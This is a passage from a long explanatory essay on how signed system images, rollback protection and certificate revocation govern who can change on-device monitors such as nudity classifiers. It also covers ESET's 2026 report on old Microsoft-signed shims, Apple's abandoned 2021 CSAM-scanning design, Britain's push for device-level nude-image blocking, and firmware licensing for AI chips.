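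Requiring two approvals for each system image protects better against key theft if the phone itself enforces the requirement. A phone that stores three public keys and requires two valid signatures won't accept an image from a thief who has only one private key. If the maker instead requires two employees to click "approve" before a server signs with a single key, a thief who obtains that key can sign images without their approval.

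A second signature protects against a dishonest employee only if the second signer examines the build independently. Checking the robot's three speed rules takes a minute. To check a classifier, the second signer could measure its miss rate on pictures the first signer could not have seen, and ask where the training data came from.

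## Old signed software, revocation and updates

A maker can guard its keys, rebuild every image on separate computers and still sign a release with a fault that nobody has noticed. The maker can't take the signature back once someone finds the fault, because the check uses only the file, the signature and the public key, and none of them changes when a better version comes out.

Suppose release 7 of a phone's system image has a nudity filter that misses pictures with a strong colour tint, and release 8 fixes it. A teenager who wants the blur off can install release 7 if the phone still accepts it, without a stolen signing key or help from someone at the factory.

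### Rollback protection, from release 7 to release 8

Rollback protection makes a device refuse a correctly signed version that is older than a stored minimum. In the Android scheme, which Google's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes, the maker includes a number called the rollback index in the data it signs. The phone keeps its own minimum in storage where the bootloader can detect tampering, and starts an image only if

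rollback index ≥ stored minimum

An attacker can't write a higher number into release 7, because the signature covers the number.

Google's *Use Verified Boot* explains why phones need rollback protection. An attacker who has taken over the kernel normally loses control at the next restart. Without rollback protection, the attacker could install an older version of Android, restart the phone into it and use its known flaws to keep control permanently. Google's *Device Integrity*, part of Android's compatibility rules, requires rollback protection for the partitions that Android uses.

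Many Android phones have two slots, each with a copy of the system, so that the phone can install an update in one while it runs from the other. If each release's rollback index equals its release number, the repair of the filter goes like this:

| Event | Slot A | Slot B | Stored minimum | Would release 7 start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone is new | 7 | Empty | 7 | Yes |
| The maker publishes release 8 | 7 | Empty | 7 | Yes |
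| The phone installs release 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Release 8 starts and works, and the system marks slot B as successful | 7 | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| The phone restarts | 7 | 8 | 8 | No |

The bootloader raises the minimum only when it is about to start a slot that the system has already marked as successful, so the phone can still return to slot A if release 8 crashes during its first start. However, this delay also means that release 7 keeps working for longer. The minimum stays at 7 on a phone whose owner ignores the update, and on one that runs release 8 for three weeks without another restart.

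Some faults don't appear the first time a phone starts a new release. Suppose release 8 repairs the filter but begins to drop emergency calls after a week. By then most phones have raised their minimum release to 8, so they refuse to start the older system in slot A. The maker has to build, test and sign release 9, perhaps with the old calling software and the repaired filter, and owners have to use release 8 until it arrives.

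Some operating systems let owners go back to an earlier version. For these, Google recommends setting the minimum allowed version as high as possible while still letting every bootable slot start. If the slots hold releases 7 and 8, the minimum is 7. Both the owner and the teenager can then go back to release 7.

Damage to the newer system can also send a device back to the older one. For devices without a screen, which might include the warehouse robot, Google suggests a setting in which a failed hash-tree check disables the current slot and restarts the device. If the robot's minimum is still 7, one damaged block in release 8 can return the robot to release 7, with any fault in its speed rules. If the minimum is 8, the robot enters a repair mode, which is safer but takes it out of service until someone fixes it.

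The maker decides whether the minimum index rises. If it gives release 8 the same index as release 7, phones will accept either, which is reasonable for a release that only adds wallpapers. Android's build tools set the index to 0 unless the maker picks another number. If the maker leaves every release at 0, rollback protection never rejects an older release.

The index also records only the order of releases, not their quality. Suppose release 8 has a worse filter than release 7, by mistake or because the maker wanted fewer complaints about blurred beach photos. The phone will raise its minimum to 8 and then refuse release 7, even though its filter is better.

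A maker can give one partition its own key and rollback index, so that a classifier stored there can get a new version and a higher minimum version without any change to the rest of the image. For weights that the phone downloads to the userdata partition, the maker has to build similar rollback protection. The code that loads the weights needs a stored minimum version, which can't safely be kept on the userdata partition because a factory reset would erase it and the phone would accept the faulty weights again.

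Owners who can unlock the bootloader can get around the minimum. Google recommends that the phone erase the user's data and reset every stored minimum to zero when the owner unlocks it, and do much the same when the owner locks it again. A phone that follows these recommendations could therefore run release 7 again after being relocked, with the maker's genuine signature. A remote server could still detect this through attestation, because the phone's certificate would contain an old digest and an old patch date.

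### Apple's approval at installation

Apple handles old signed software mainly by controlling which versions people can install. According to Apple, a device that is about to update sends Apple's server the hashes of the parts to be installed, a random number and the unique ID of its chip. If Apple still permits that version, the server adds the ID to the hashes and signs the result. The device checks this signature whenever it starts, so a system copied from another iPhone is rejected. The random number helps prevent an attacker from reusing a saved reply.

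Once Apple stops approving release 7, nobody should be able to install it. An iPhone that already runs release 7 can keep running it, because the start-up check doesn't contact the server again. If release 8 turned out to be worse, Apple could approve release 7 again, whereas an Android phone with a raised minimum would reject it. But Apple's approach requires a connection to Apple for every update.

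Macs with Intel processors and a T2 chip have an optional setting called Medium Security, which accepts signatures that never expire and are valid on any such Mac. Apple says this setting doesn't attempt to prevent rollback.

### Expiry and revocation

Rollback protection deals with successive versions of one system. A PC may start boot programs from dozens of companies that share no version numbering, so its makers need other ways to withdraw trust.

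| Method | What the device rejects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a certificate | Possibly nothing | The date matters only if the checking program uses it |
| Revocation by file | One exact file, identified by its hash | Every faulty build needs a separate entry |
| Revocation by certificate | Everything signed under that certificate | Good software stops working too |
| Revocation by version | Every build of a component below a minimum | Older checking programs don't apply the rule |

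The issuer sets a certificate's expiry date when it creates the certificate, before anyone knows which files will turn out to be faulty. Revocation is decided later, in response to something that has gone wrong.

Some systems do enforce expiry. The certificates that Windows PCs use to verify Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the Windows version. According to Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026), PCs without replacement certificates will then lose access to Windows Update. Owners of supported versions can restore access by manually installing the right update.

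PC firmware ignores the expiry date of the certificates used to verify boot programs. If it enforced the date, a PC might fail to start because its clock was wrong, or because its maker had gone out of business and never supplied a new certificate.

Revoking individual files is precise, but the list of forbidden hashes takes up space in the firmware. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, from the security software company ESET, quotes figures from Red Hat's bootloader team about BootHole, a set of flaws found in 2020. The response to BootHole added three certificates and 150 file hashes to the forbidden list. These took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that PCs typically have for this purpose, so two more incidents of the same size would nearly have filled the rest. A list of forbidden AI model hashes would also grow quickly, because a developer who had published one faulty model in 20 quantized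 versions would need to ban 20 hashes.

Banning a signing certificate takes a single entry but blocks every boot program that has only that certificate's signature. Microsoft intends to ban the 2011 certificate behind its own Windows boot programs because of BlackLotus, malware that exploited old versions of them. Once a PC applies that ban, it will reject old Windows recovery disks whose boot programs have only the 2011 signature.

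Revocation by version works much like Android's rollback index. Linux boot programs use a scheme called SBAT. Each program's signature covers its name and a generation number, which its developers raise when they fix a security flaw. The PC stores a minimum number for each name, so raising that minimum can block every earlier build. Microsoft introduced a similar scheme for its boot manager in April 2024.

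### Eleven forgotten boot loaders

In July 2026 ESET reported a case in which several of these methods had failed together. Its researchers had found 11 old boot loaders, all signed by Microsoft, that could bypass Secure Boot on most PCs with UEFI firmware. Microsoft had signed the files for legitimate products, with no stolen key or break-in involved, and nobody had withdrawn its approval when they became unsafe.

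The files were shims, small programs that start before Linux or another boot tool. Linux developers release new boot software too often to have Microsoft sign each version, so Microsoft signs the shim once, and the shim contains a certificate belonging to the company that uses it. The shim then accepts any later boot program signed under that certificate. The 11 shims came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and other products, including exam software for Finland's Matriculation Examination Board.

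This arrangement extended Microsoft's trust to many other programs. Some shims accepted fewer than ten and others nearly a hundred, dating from 2013 to 2025. Many of these programs had publicly known flaws. A PC was exposed even if its owner had never installed any of the products, because an attacker could supply the old files. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) compares this to attacks in which an intruder installs an old driver that is faulty but correctly signed.

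The old shims also failed to apply newer bans on outdated boot programs. Shims have supported SBAT, which sets these bans by version, since version 15.3, and all 11 were version 0.9 or earlier. They would start a boot program even if most of the industry had agreed it was too old to trust. A version rule works only if an attacker can't choose a checking program that predates the rule.

One flaw in the shims could make them fail to detect a revoked certificate. The shim project had fixed the flaw in its source code about ten years earlier, but signed copies of the unfixed program remained valid on PCs around the world. The flaw received an official identification number only after ESET's report.

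Nobody had a complete list of the shims that needed revoking. According to Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure*, a public project has documented the shims submitted for signing since 2017, but no comparable record covers earlier ones. More of those earlier shims may therefore still be in circulation.

ESET reported the shims to CERT/CC on 16 February 2026. The parties planned to publish on 19 May but postponed to 9 June, 113 days after the report, when Microsoft released an update that added all 11 hashes to the forbidden list. ESET demonstrated the problem with a proof of concept but doesn't describe any real attack that used these shims.

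The Microsoft certificate behind the 11 signatures, issued in 2011, expired on 27 June, 18 days after the revocation. ESET explains that the expiry made no difference, because the certificate stayed on PCs' allowed lists. A PC would have kept starting the old shims after that date until it installed the June update.

Removing a faulty program from a download page doesn't stop existing copies from running either. Another CERT/CC note by Sarvepalli covers boot programs signed by PC makers, which ESET had also reported. Gigabyte promised to remove one such program from its firmware package, but copies people had already downloaded would keep their valid signatures. Sarvepalli therefore also advises administrators to check that their PCs' forbidden lists block the faulty programs.

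If a warehouse robot's computer trusted the 2011 certificate and had missed the June update, the shift manager could have used an old shim as effectively as a leaked key.

### The move to Microsoft's 2023 certificates

The expired certificate was one of three from 2011 that Microsoft has been replacing with versions from 2023. Microsoft (2025) lists these dates:

| 2011 certificate | Purpose | Expired |
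|---|---|---|
| KEK CA 2011 | Approves changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | 24 June 2026 |
| UEFI CA 2011 | Signs other companies' boot programs and firmware for add-on cards | 27 June 2026 |
| Windows Production PCA 2011 | Signs the Windows boot loader | 19 October 2026 |

After the old certificates expire, PCs without the new ones still start and install ordinary Windows updates. However, they no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, including new versions of the Windows boot manager and new entries for the forbidden list. They therefore continue to accept the old software they already trust, even if some of it is later found to be unsafe.

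Microsoft's old UEFI certificate covered both boot programs and the firmware on add-on cards, such as graphics cards. The 2023 replacements cover them separately, so a PC can trust a graphics card's firmware without also trusting every shim that Microsoft signs.

The rollout has been slow because some older firmware doesn't handle the change properly. In February, Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) warned that a fraction of PCs would first need new firmware from their manufacturers. In June, a Windows update extended automatic delivery to most supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026). Another update added more PCs to the automatic rollout in September.

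All three expiry dates have now passed, and it is unclear how many PCs still lack the new certificates. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*, a Czech report from shortly before the October date, said Microsoft had published no figure. Some of those PCs can't store the new certificates because of firmware or hardware limits. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* says Windows 10 PCs get the certificates only if they are still supported, which can include paid extended support.

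### A monitor that nobody can change

The simplest way to stop people from weakening a monitor is to make it permanent. A maker could put the robot's speed rules or the phone's classifier in read-only memory. Then no thief, employee or government could replace the monitor on an existing device. Nobody could repair it either, so every device would keep its monitor's original faults for as long as it ran.

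If the maker can update the monitor, it can repair those faults, but it can also change the monitor in any other way by signing a new release. Preventing everyone else from changing it may still be valuable. This protects against a teenager or a malicious app, though not against the company or anyone who can compel it.

The right choice depends on how well people can check the monitor before they make it permanent. A designer could reasonably make some of the robot's three rules permanent. She could write a maximum speed of 1.5 metres per second into code that no update can change, and let signed updates lower the limit but not raise it. A classifier can't have such a one-way rule, because nobody can tell from 300 million new weights whether they make the filter stricter. People will also keep finding pictures that the filter misses, which is reason enough not to make a classifier permanent.

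### Three ways to deliver a repair

| Route | What it can repair | Speed | How the old fault can persist or return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system release | Everything in the image | Usually weeks to months, faster in an emergency | The owner doesn't install the release |
| Apple's Background Security Improvements | Safari, its WebKit engine and other system libraries | Between system releases | The owner removes the improvement |
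| Separately signed model | The weights and any files signed with them | Days to about a month | The device still accepts the old model |

A full release lets the maker test all the parts together, but each repair may have to wait for the others. Mendes (2026), in *Apple addressed 329 unique security vulnerabilities across today’s updates*, reported that Apple's system updates of 26 October 2026 fixed at least 329 security flaws. Some of those repairs had probably been ready for a while.

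Apple can also put out a full release quickly. SlashGear's *The Latest iOS 26 Update Blocks A Serious Security Threat* describes a flaw in the iPhone's graphics code. Apple knew of a report that attackers might have used the flaw against specific people, and fixed it for iPhones still on iOS 26 in an ordinary numbered release, iOS 26.7.1.

Background Security Improvements let Apple fix components in its sealed extension images without waiting for the next regular update. An August 2026 copy of Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* lists only one public release, a WebKit fix from 17 March. SecurityWeek reports that devices with automatic installation turned off don't receive these fixes until the next regular update.

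These improvements would also be a poor way to repair a safety monitor, because the owner can remove them. Each one comes with an "antipatch" that undoes it, in case the repair makes apps crash. That is sensible for a browser engine, since the owner normally wants the repair, but a teenager who disliked a repaired nudity filter could use the antipatch to restore the faulty version, still validly signed by Apple.

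A separately signed model can reach devices fastest, and frequent releases are less dangerous than they may seem. Suppose each new classifier has a 2 per cent chance of a serious new fault, and the maker always repairs the fault in the next release. With 12 releases a year, the average phone spends

12 × 0.02 × 1 month = 0.24 months

a year with such a fault. With four releases a year, it spends

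4 × 0.02 × 3 months = 0.24 months

Monthly releases introduce faults three times as often but remove them three times as fast. They also allow quicker fixes for weaknesses that outsiders discover, such as the tinted pictures. But if each monthly release gets only a third of the testing, its chance of a fault may well exceed 2 per cent, and the advantage could disappear.

### Security updates under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

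European law now discourages makers from shipping monitors that nobody can repair. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, sets security requirements for most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Act largely excludes medical devices and cars because other EU laws cover them.

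The Act requires makers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, which must be at least five years unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Makers must provide security updates without delay and, in most cases, free of charge. Each update must remain available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is longer.

Security updates must install automatically by default where appropriate for the product. The owner must be able to postpone them or opt out. This protects owners from unwanted changes to their devices, but someone restrained by a monitor may also be able to refuse updates that fix it. An employer or a children's chat service could respond by blocking devices that run old software.

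Makers must also provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. A phone could then get an urgent kernel fix and keep the classifier that a children's chat service had approved.

The Act is less clear about when a maker must repair the classifier itself. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets an app switch the filter off clearly fits, but a filter that misses 1 per cent of ordinary pictures by chance probably doesn't. The definition doesn't settle the case of a tint that reliably defeats the filter.

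### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Medical devices raise the same conflict under stricter rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies may sell them, and a significant change can require another review. A company that retrained an AI model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for reviews.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

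- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining a model on images from new kinds of scanner.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control the risks.

Suppose a program marks possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the company release a retrained version without a new submission if that version finds at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The plan wouldn't cover a version that finds only 91 per cent, or a change to the program's intended use, such as looking for tumours as well.

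Such a plan limits what the signer may do without fixing the exact weights. It would also suit a phone's nudity filter: an outside body could approve the test and the pass marks once, and the maker could sign a new classifier each month. Someone would still have to inspect the maker's records or repeat the tests.

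## Who decides what the signed image contains

An outside body that approves the tests for a nudity filter takes one decision away from the phone's maker. The maker still makes others, including whether the phone has a filter at all, what the filter looks for, and what happens when it finds something. A signature determines who can change a monitor, but not whether they should have that power.

The maker has the most direct control, because it chooses what the image contains and signs it. The owner can buy a different phone, put off updates and, if the maker permits it, unlock the bootloader and install another system. The state normally has no signing key, but it can order the maker to add, alter or remove a monitor, and it can ban the sale of devices without one. The person the monitor restrains, such as a teenager whose parents own her phone, may have none of these powers.

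Protecting the signing key does not stop a government from ordering the maker to change the image. A maker that obeys signs the new image with its own key, after its usual review, and every phone accepts it. Stronger tamper resistance also makes it harder for users to undo the change the government demanded.

### Apple's child-safety design of 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced two features that raised this problem. The first was a classifier in the Messages app that would warn children before they viewed or sent a sexually explicit picture. Parents could choose to be notified if a child under 13 went ahead. The phone would send nothing to Apple.

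The second feature applied to adults too. It would search for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos on their way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. Apple planned it in five steps:

1. Child-safety organisations compute a perceptual hash of each known abuse image and send the hashes to Apple. A perceptual hash, unlike SHA-256, is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Apple's version was called NeuralHash.
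2. Apple puts an encrypted database of these hashes into the system image.
3. The phone compares each photo with the database before uploading it. The encryption hides the result from anyone examining the phone. The phone uploads the result in a sealed "safety voucher", together with a reduced version of the photo.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only when an account has passed a threshold, initially 30 matches.
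5. The servers check the opened pictures with a second hash function, and an Apple employee then looks at them. If they show abuse, the employee disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation.

The threshold was there to deal with accidental matches. Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with the database and found three false matches, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million. If errors are independent, a library of n photos has an average of λ = n ÷ 1,000,000 false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 is approximately

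λ³⁰ e^(−λ) ÷ 30!

For five million photos, λ is 5 and the chance is about 2 in 100 trillion, far below Apple's ceiling of one in a trillion. The errors may not be entirely independent, since a burst of near-identical photos could all match if one does. But the margin is large.

In its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) argued that users would not have to trust Apple, or any single government, to know that the system worked as advertised. The argument has five premises:

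1. The classifier, the database, the matching code and the threshold reach the phone only as part of the signed system.
2. Apple gives every user in the world the same signed system.
3. Apple publishes the database's root hash for each version, and users can compare it with the one on their own phone.
4. Every entry in the database comes from at least two organisations in separate jurisdictions.
5. Apple's employees check every match, and Apple will refuse any demand to search for or report other material.

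Apple concluded that it could not give selected users a different database, even under coercion, and that a secret change to the database would not be enough to get an innocent person reported.

### Testing Apple's premises

Delivering the database inside the signed system stops outsiders, but not Apple, from altering it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by 14 security researchers, argues that only policy decisions keep such a scanner from searching for other material. An ordinary software update could extend the scanner from photos to text, voice or video.

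Signing doesn't keep the code secret either. According to Abelson and colleagues, outsiders needed barely two weeks to reverse engineer a version of NeuralHash that was already in iOS 14. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made pictures whose hashes matched those of chosen images. Apple's calculation about accidental matches wouldn't apply if someone deliberately sent a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures of this kind. Apple planned to keep a second hash function on its servers to catch them.

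Apple's practice is to give everyone the same system, but the phone doesn't enforce that promise. Apple's server approves each installation separately, so Apple could technically approve a special build for one person.

Identical software can also treat people differently. Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, explains in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that Apple could put every country's forbidden pictures into one worldwide database. Its servers could then ignore any match that wasn't forbidden in the user's country. Alternatively, the phone's software could read different parts of the database in different countries. Researchers might find that rule by inspecting the phone, but they couldn't inspect a filter on Apple's servers.

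Publishing the root hash would make a special build riskier for Apple, because a user might notice that their phone's hash doesn't match the published one. But the user would read the hash in the phone's own settings, and a modified phone could display the expected value. Rescorla points out that researchers who check the code Apple distributes learn nothing about the code on a particular phone. Better evidence would have to come from outside the operating system, for example from attestation by separate hardware.

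Two users with the same root hash know that they have the same database, but not what is in it. They can't check by looking at the original pictures, which are illegal to possess in many countries. Apple offered to show auditors, on its own premises, that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly. Such an audit would catch an entry that Apple had added by itself but not one that two organisations had wrongly supplied. (A transparency log would have the same limitation.)

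Requiring each entry to come from two jurisdictions makes a wrong entry less likely. If one government forced its national organisation to add a photo of a protest, Apple would discard the entry unless an organisation in another jurisdiction had also supplied it. But governments can cooperate. Rescorla mentions the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do with a list that came from both Russia and Belarus.

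An attacker might not need any cooperation to make the database match a political image. Abelson and colleagues describe how someone could alter a real abuse image until it had the same perceptual hash as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. If the altered image reached organisations in two countries, each could add it in good faith, and the database would then match the protest photo.

Apple planned to catch wrong entries in the database through human review. An employee who opened a match and saw a protest would not report it. This review is the strongest part of the design, and it protects well against a secret change to the database. It works less well against a government that can give Apple orders, because that government could also demand that Apple report the protest photos or lower the threshold. Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to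 data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian app store.

Apple's design would therefore have made it hard to single someone out in secret, but it couldn't have prevented a change imposed on everyone. If a law required Apple to search for pictures of a banned flag, Apple could add them to the next release and publish the new root hash, and every phone would show the matching hash. The signature wouldn't discourage this, but having to apply the change to everyone would to some extent, because more people might notice it and a company has commercial reasons not to impose one country's censorship on all its customers.

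### Why Apple dropped the database

Opponents gave Apple executives a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, according to EFF, the digital-rights group whose supporters organised the protest. Apple postponed the database scheme in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The company said that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data", in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*.

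Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative complained about the decision. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that Apple had found the scheme "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' privacy and security, as TidBITS's *Apple explains pullback from CSAM photo scanning* (2023) reported. The full letter, which Pitz, in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, reproduces, gives four main reasons:

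- Scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves.
- Searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others, and in other messaging systems.
- A system built for one government might have to serve other governments too.
- Scanners make mistakes, and on other platforms they had incriminated parents who shared innocent pictures of their babies.

Neuenschwander also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. Apple had tried to answer that question in its threat model two years earlier with the signed system, the root hash and the two jurisdictions, none of which he mentions in his letter.

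The letter doesn't identify a technical flaw in that design either. The warning about data thieves applies better to ordinary server scanning than to the 2021 scheme, in which Apple couldn't open any vouchers below the threshold. Apple seems to have changed its mind mainly about what governments would ask for once the system existed.

Apple kept the nudity classifier and released it in December 2021 as Communication Safety. By August 2023, Apple had turned it on by default for child accounts and extended it to video and more parts of the system. A mistake by this classifier is much less serious than a false report, because Apple doesn't learn about it and nobody calls the police.

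### Britain's demand for nudity blocking

On 8 June 2026 the British government gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's phones and tablets. According to the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the block should cover the whole device, including phones people already own, and only adults who had proved their age should be able to turn it off. If the companies failed to act, the government would legislate. It threatened fines and was considering criminal liability for executives as a last resort.

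The government argued that existing protections left too much of the phone uncovered. Apple had introduced age checks and turned on its safety features for British users who hadn't shown that they were over 18, but its nudity detection didn't cover the camera, search or many messaging apps. The government pointed to SafeToNet's HarmBlock, the filter in the HMD Fuse, as proof that a complete block was possible. It quoted the company's chairman calling the technology "tamperproof".

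The Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026) sets out the child-protection case. The foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, wants to stop such images from coming into existence. Abusers often trick or pressure children into photographing themselves. Of the 311,610 reports of abuse material that the charity acted on in 2025, 85 per cent included at least one picture or video of this kind. (It calls such material "self-generated" but dislikes the term, because it seems to blame the child.)

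The 85 per cent figure makes the potential benefit look larger than it is, because a whole report counts if it contains one such picture. Counted individually, 25 per cent of the images and 45 per cent of the videos were self-generated, or about 27 per cent overall. That is still about 140,000 pictures and videos in one year. A camera that blocked them would help those children in a way that later removal can't.

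Critics objected to both the filter and the age checks. Malwarebytes' *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) quotes the messaging company Signal, which argued that scanning on the phone was little comfort because the government would decide what to scan for, "nudity today and political speech tomorrow". Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, warned that children could use a phone registered to an adult, and that compulsory identity checks would end anonymity online.

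Signal makes the same objection that Abelson and colleagues made to Apple's design, and it applies here with some differences. The British government wants the phone to block pictures without collecting any data, so the filter would not report anyone. A nudity classifier also can't recognise political speech, so the maker would have to supply a new model to do that. But once the operating system can block any picture in any app, the maker can supply that model in an ordinary signed update.

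Filters are built into the operating system so that they can cover every app. Abelson and colleagues note that people can avoid a scanner in one app by switching to another, whereas one in the operating system can monitor all apps and potentially control the whole device. Their example of the danger is Green Dam, which China required on new PCs from 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. A flaw in its code let any website the user visited take over the PC. Isolating the classifier would reduce the risk of such a takeover, but it wouldn't limit what the maker could later make the filter block.

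### From children's phones to everyone's

The companies made some changes during the summer, but not enough for the government. On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that it would legislate. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, published the next day, gives three principles for the law:

- It must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, with any feature of the device or any third-party app.
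- The filter must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- The only way around it should be for an adult to pass a robust age check.

The government also said it would reconsider the need for a law if the companies introduced the protections themselves. According to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*, Apple said it had shared plans to strengthen Communication Safety, and Google said it was pleased with the progress so far. The companies had told ministers that a filter might block pictures that people had good reason to take, such as a photo for a doctor. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called on-device scanning "the least evil approach" but said it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

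No classifier can meet the first principle's standard of "impossible", because every filter misses some pictures. A workable law would therefore need to set maximum rates for misses and false alarms, and a test for both, but none of the three principles does so.

By November the details were still missing. *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the legislation will have to be technically feasible and proportionate under Britain's Human Rights Act. The firm also repeats a warning from the trade association techUK that scanning on this scale would require a fundamental change in how devices handle data, and could exclude adults who can't or won't prove their age.

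LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain* reported that campaigners, including the former ministers Jess Phillips and Lord Nash, meanwhile wanted to go further and have every device block abuse images, whoever owned it. They had a reasonable argument from the same Internet Watch Foundation data. About 73 per cent of the material from 2025 was not self-generated, and adults had probably recorded it on their own devices, so a filter on children's phones would miss it. In a poll released with the proposal, 80 per cent of people supported such blocking on their own devices and 5 per cent opposed it.

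According to *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys*, a German report based on the Observer's coverage, the proposal also covers AI-generated images and live video and could reach phones already in use through compulsory updates. In an interview covered by LBC's *Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*, Nandy said the government was "actively looking at" a block for all smartphones. She also said she had run out of patience with the technology companies.

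Detecting abuse images on everyone's phones would be much harder than blocking all nudity on children's phones. The filter would have to distinguish abuse from lawful pictures of adults, and almost all the pictures it examined would be innocent. Suppose one picture in 100,000 shows abuse, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of abuse images but wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000. Among 100,000 pictures, it would flag about one abuse image and 100 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the pictures it flagged would show abuse.

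Matching pictures against a database of known images would produce far fewer errors, at 0.003 false matches per 100,000 pictures if the rate Apple measured in 2021 held. But this method can't recognise a newly generated image or a live video, and it revives the dispute over who controls the database.

The discussion moved from children's phones to everyone's in about five months. This somewhat supports the prediction by Abelson and colleagues that governments would face pressure to extend any scanning system. It isn't evidence of the secret abuse they feared, because campaigners made the proposal openly, it concerns material that is already illegal, and the government has not adopted it.

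### The case for owner control

One response is to let the owner decide what the phone runs. An owner who can unlock the bootloader can remove a monitor she considers unjust, whether the maker or a government put it there. She can also keep using the phone after its maker stops updating it, and researchers can examine the system more easily. If the phone lets her register her own key, she also keeps verified boot.

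The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' right to change their software, wrote a similar idea into version 3 of its GNU General Public License (GPLv3) in 2007. It was reacting to TiVo, a video recorder that ran Linux. TiVo's maker published its modified source code, as the earlier version of the licence required, so owners could read and edit it, but the recorder would not run any version they had changed.

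GPLv3 therefore requires a company that sells a consumer product containing GPLv3 software to supply whatever the owner needs to install and run a modified version, including any authorisation keys. The company can keep its own private key if it gives owners another way to do this, such as registering their own key. It doesn't have to support or update the modified version.

The rule exempts software that nobody can replace, for example because it is in read-only memory. The foundation accepted immutable software as long as the maker could not change it either. It rejected devices that the maker could still change but the owner could not, which is how most signed system images work.

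The rule affects few of the devices discussed here. The Linux kernel uses version 2 of the GPL, which has no explicit rule about keys, so an Android phone maker can lock the kernel. The rule covers only consumer products, so it doesn't apply to a warehouse robot. But a company that built a phone's nudity filter from GPLv3 code would have to let the phone's owner replace it.

An owner who can remove a monitor can defeat one meant to restrain owners, but many monitors are meant to restrain someone else. Parents usually own their child's phone, and a company owns the robot that the shift manager wants to speed up. The maker could let the owner set a password for unlocking the bootloader. Android also erases the phone during unlocking, which would make a teenager's attempt hard to hide. Letting owners remove the monitor would also be compatible with Britain's plan for children's phones, which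 lets verified adults turn the filter off.

Attestation allows another compromise when a monitor protects people who interact with the device remotely. The owner may install whatever she likes, but a children's chat service can refuse a modified phone. That refusal will also turn away owners who had good reasons for the change.

Neither arrangement helps with a filter for abuse images on adults' phones, because the filter is meant to stop the phone's owner, who may not need any service that checks his phone. To make the filter work against a determined owner, a government would have to stop all owners from unlocking the bootloader. To restrain a small minority, it would take away everyone's freedom to modify their phones, and some of that minority would switch to an old or foreign phone.

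### Usage limits in the firmware of AI chips

Some researchers want to restrain the owners of other hardware, the specialised chips that companies use to train large AI models. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) proposes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

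A simple version of such a scheme could work like this:

1. The chip maker signs firmware that contains the regulator's public key.
2. The regulator signs a licence with the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of, say, 1,000 hours.
3. The firmware checks the signature and the chip's identity. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last licence, so that the owner can't use a licence twice.
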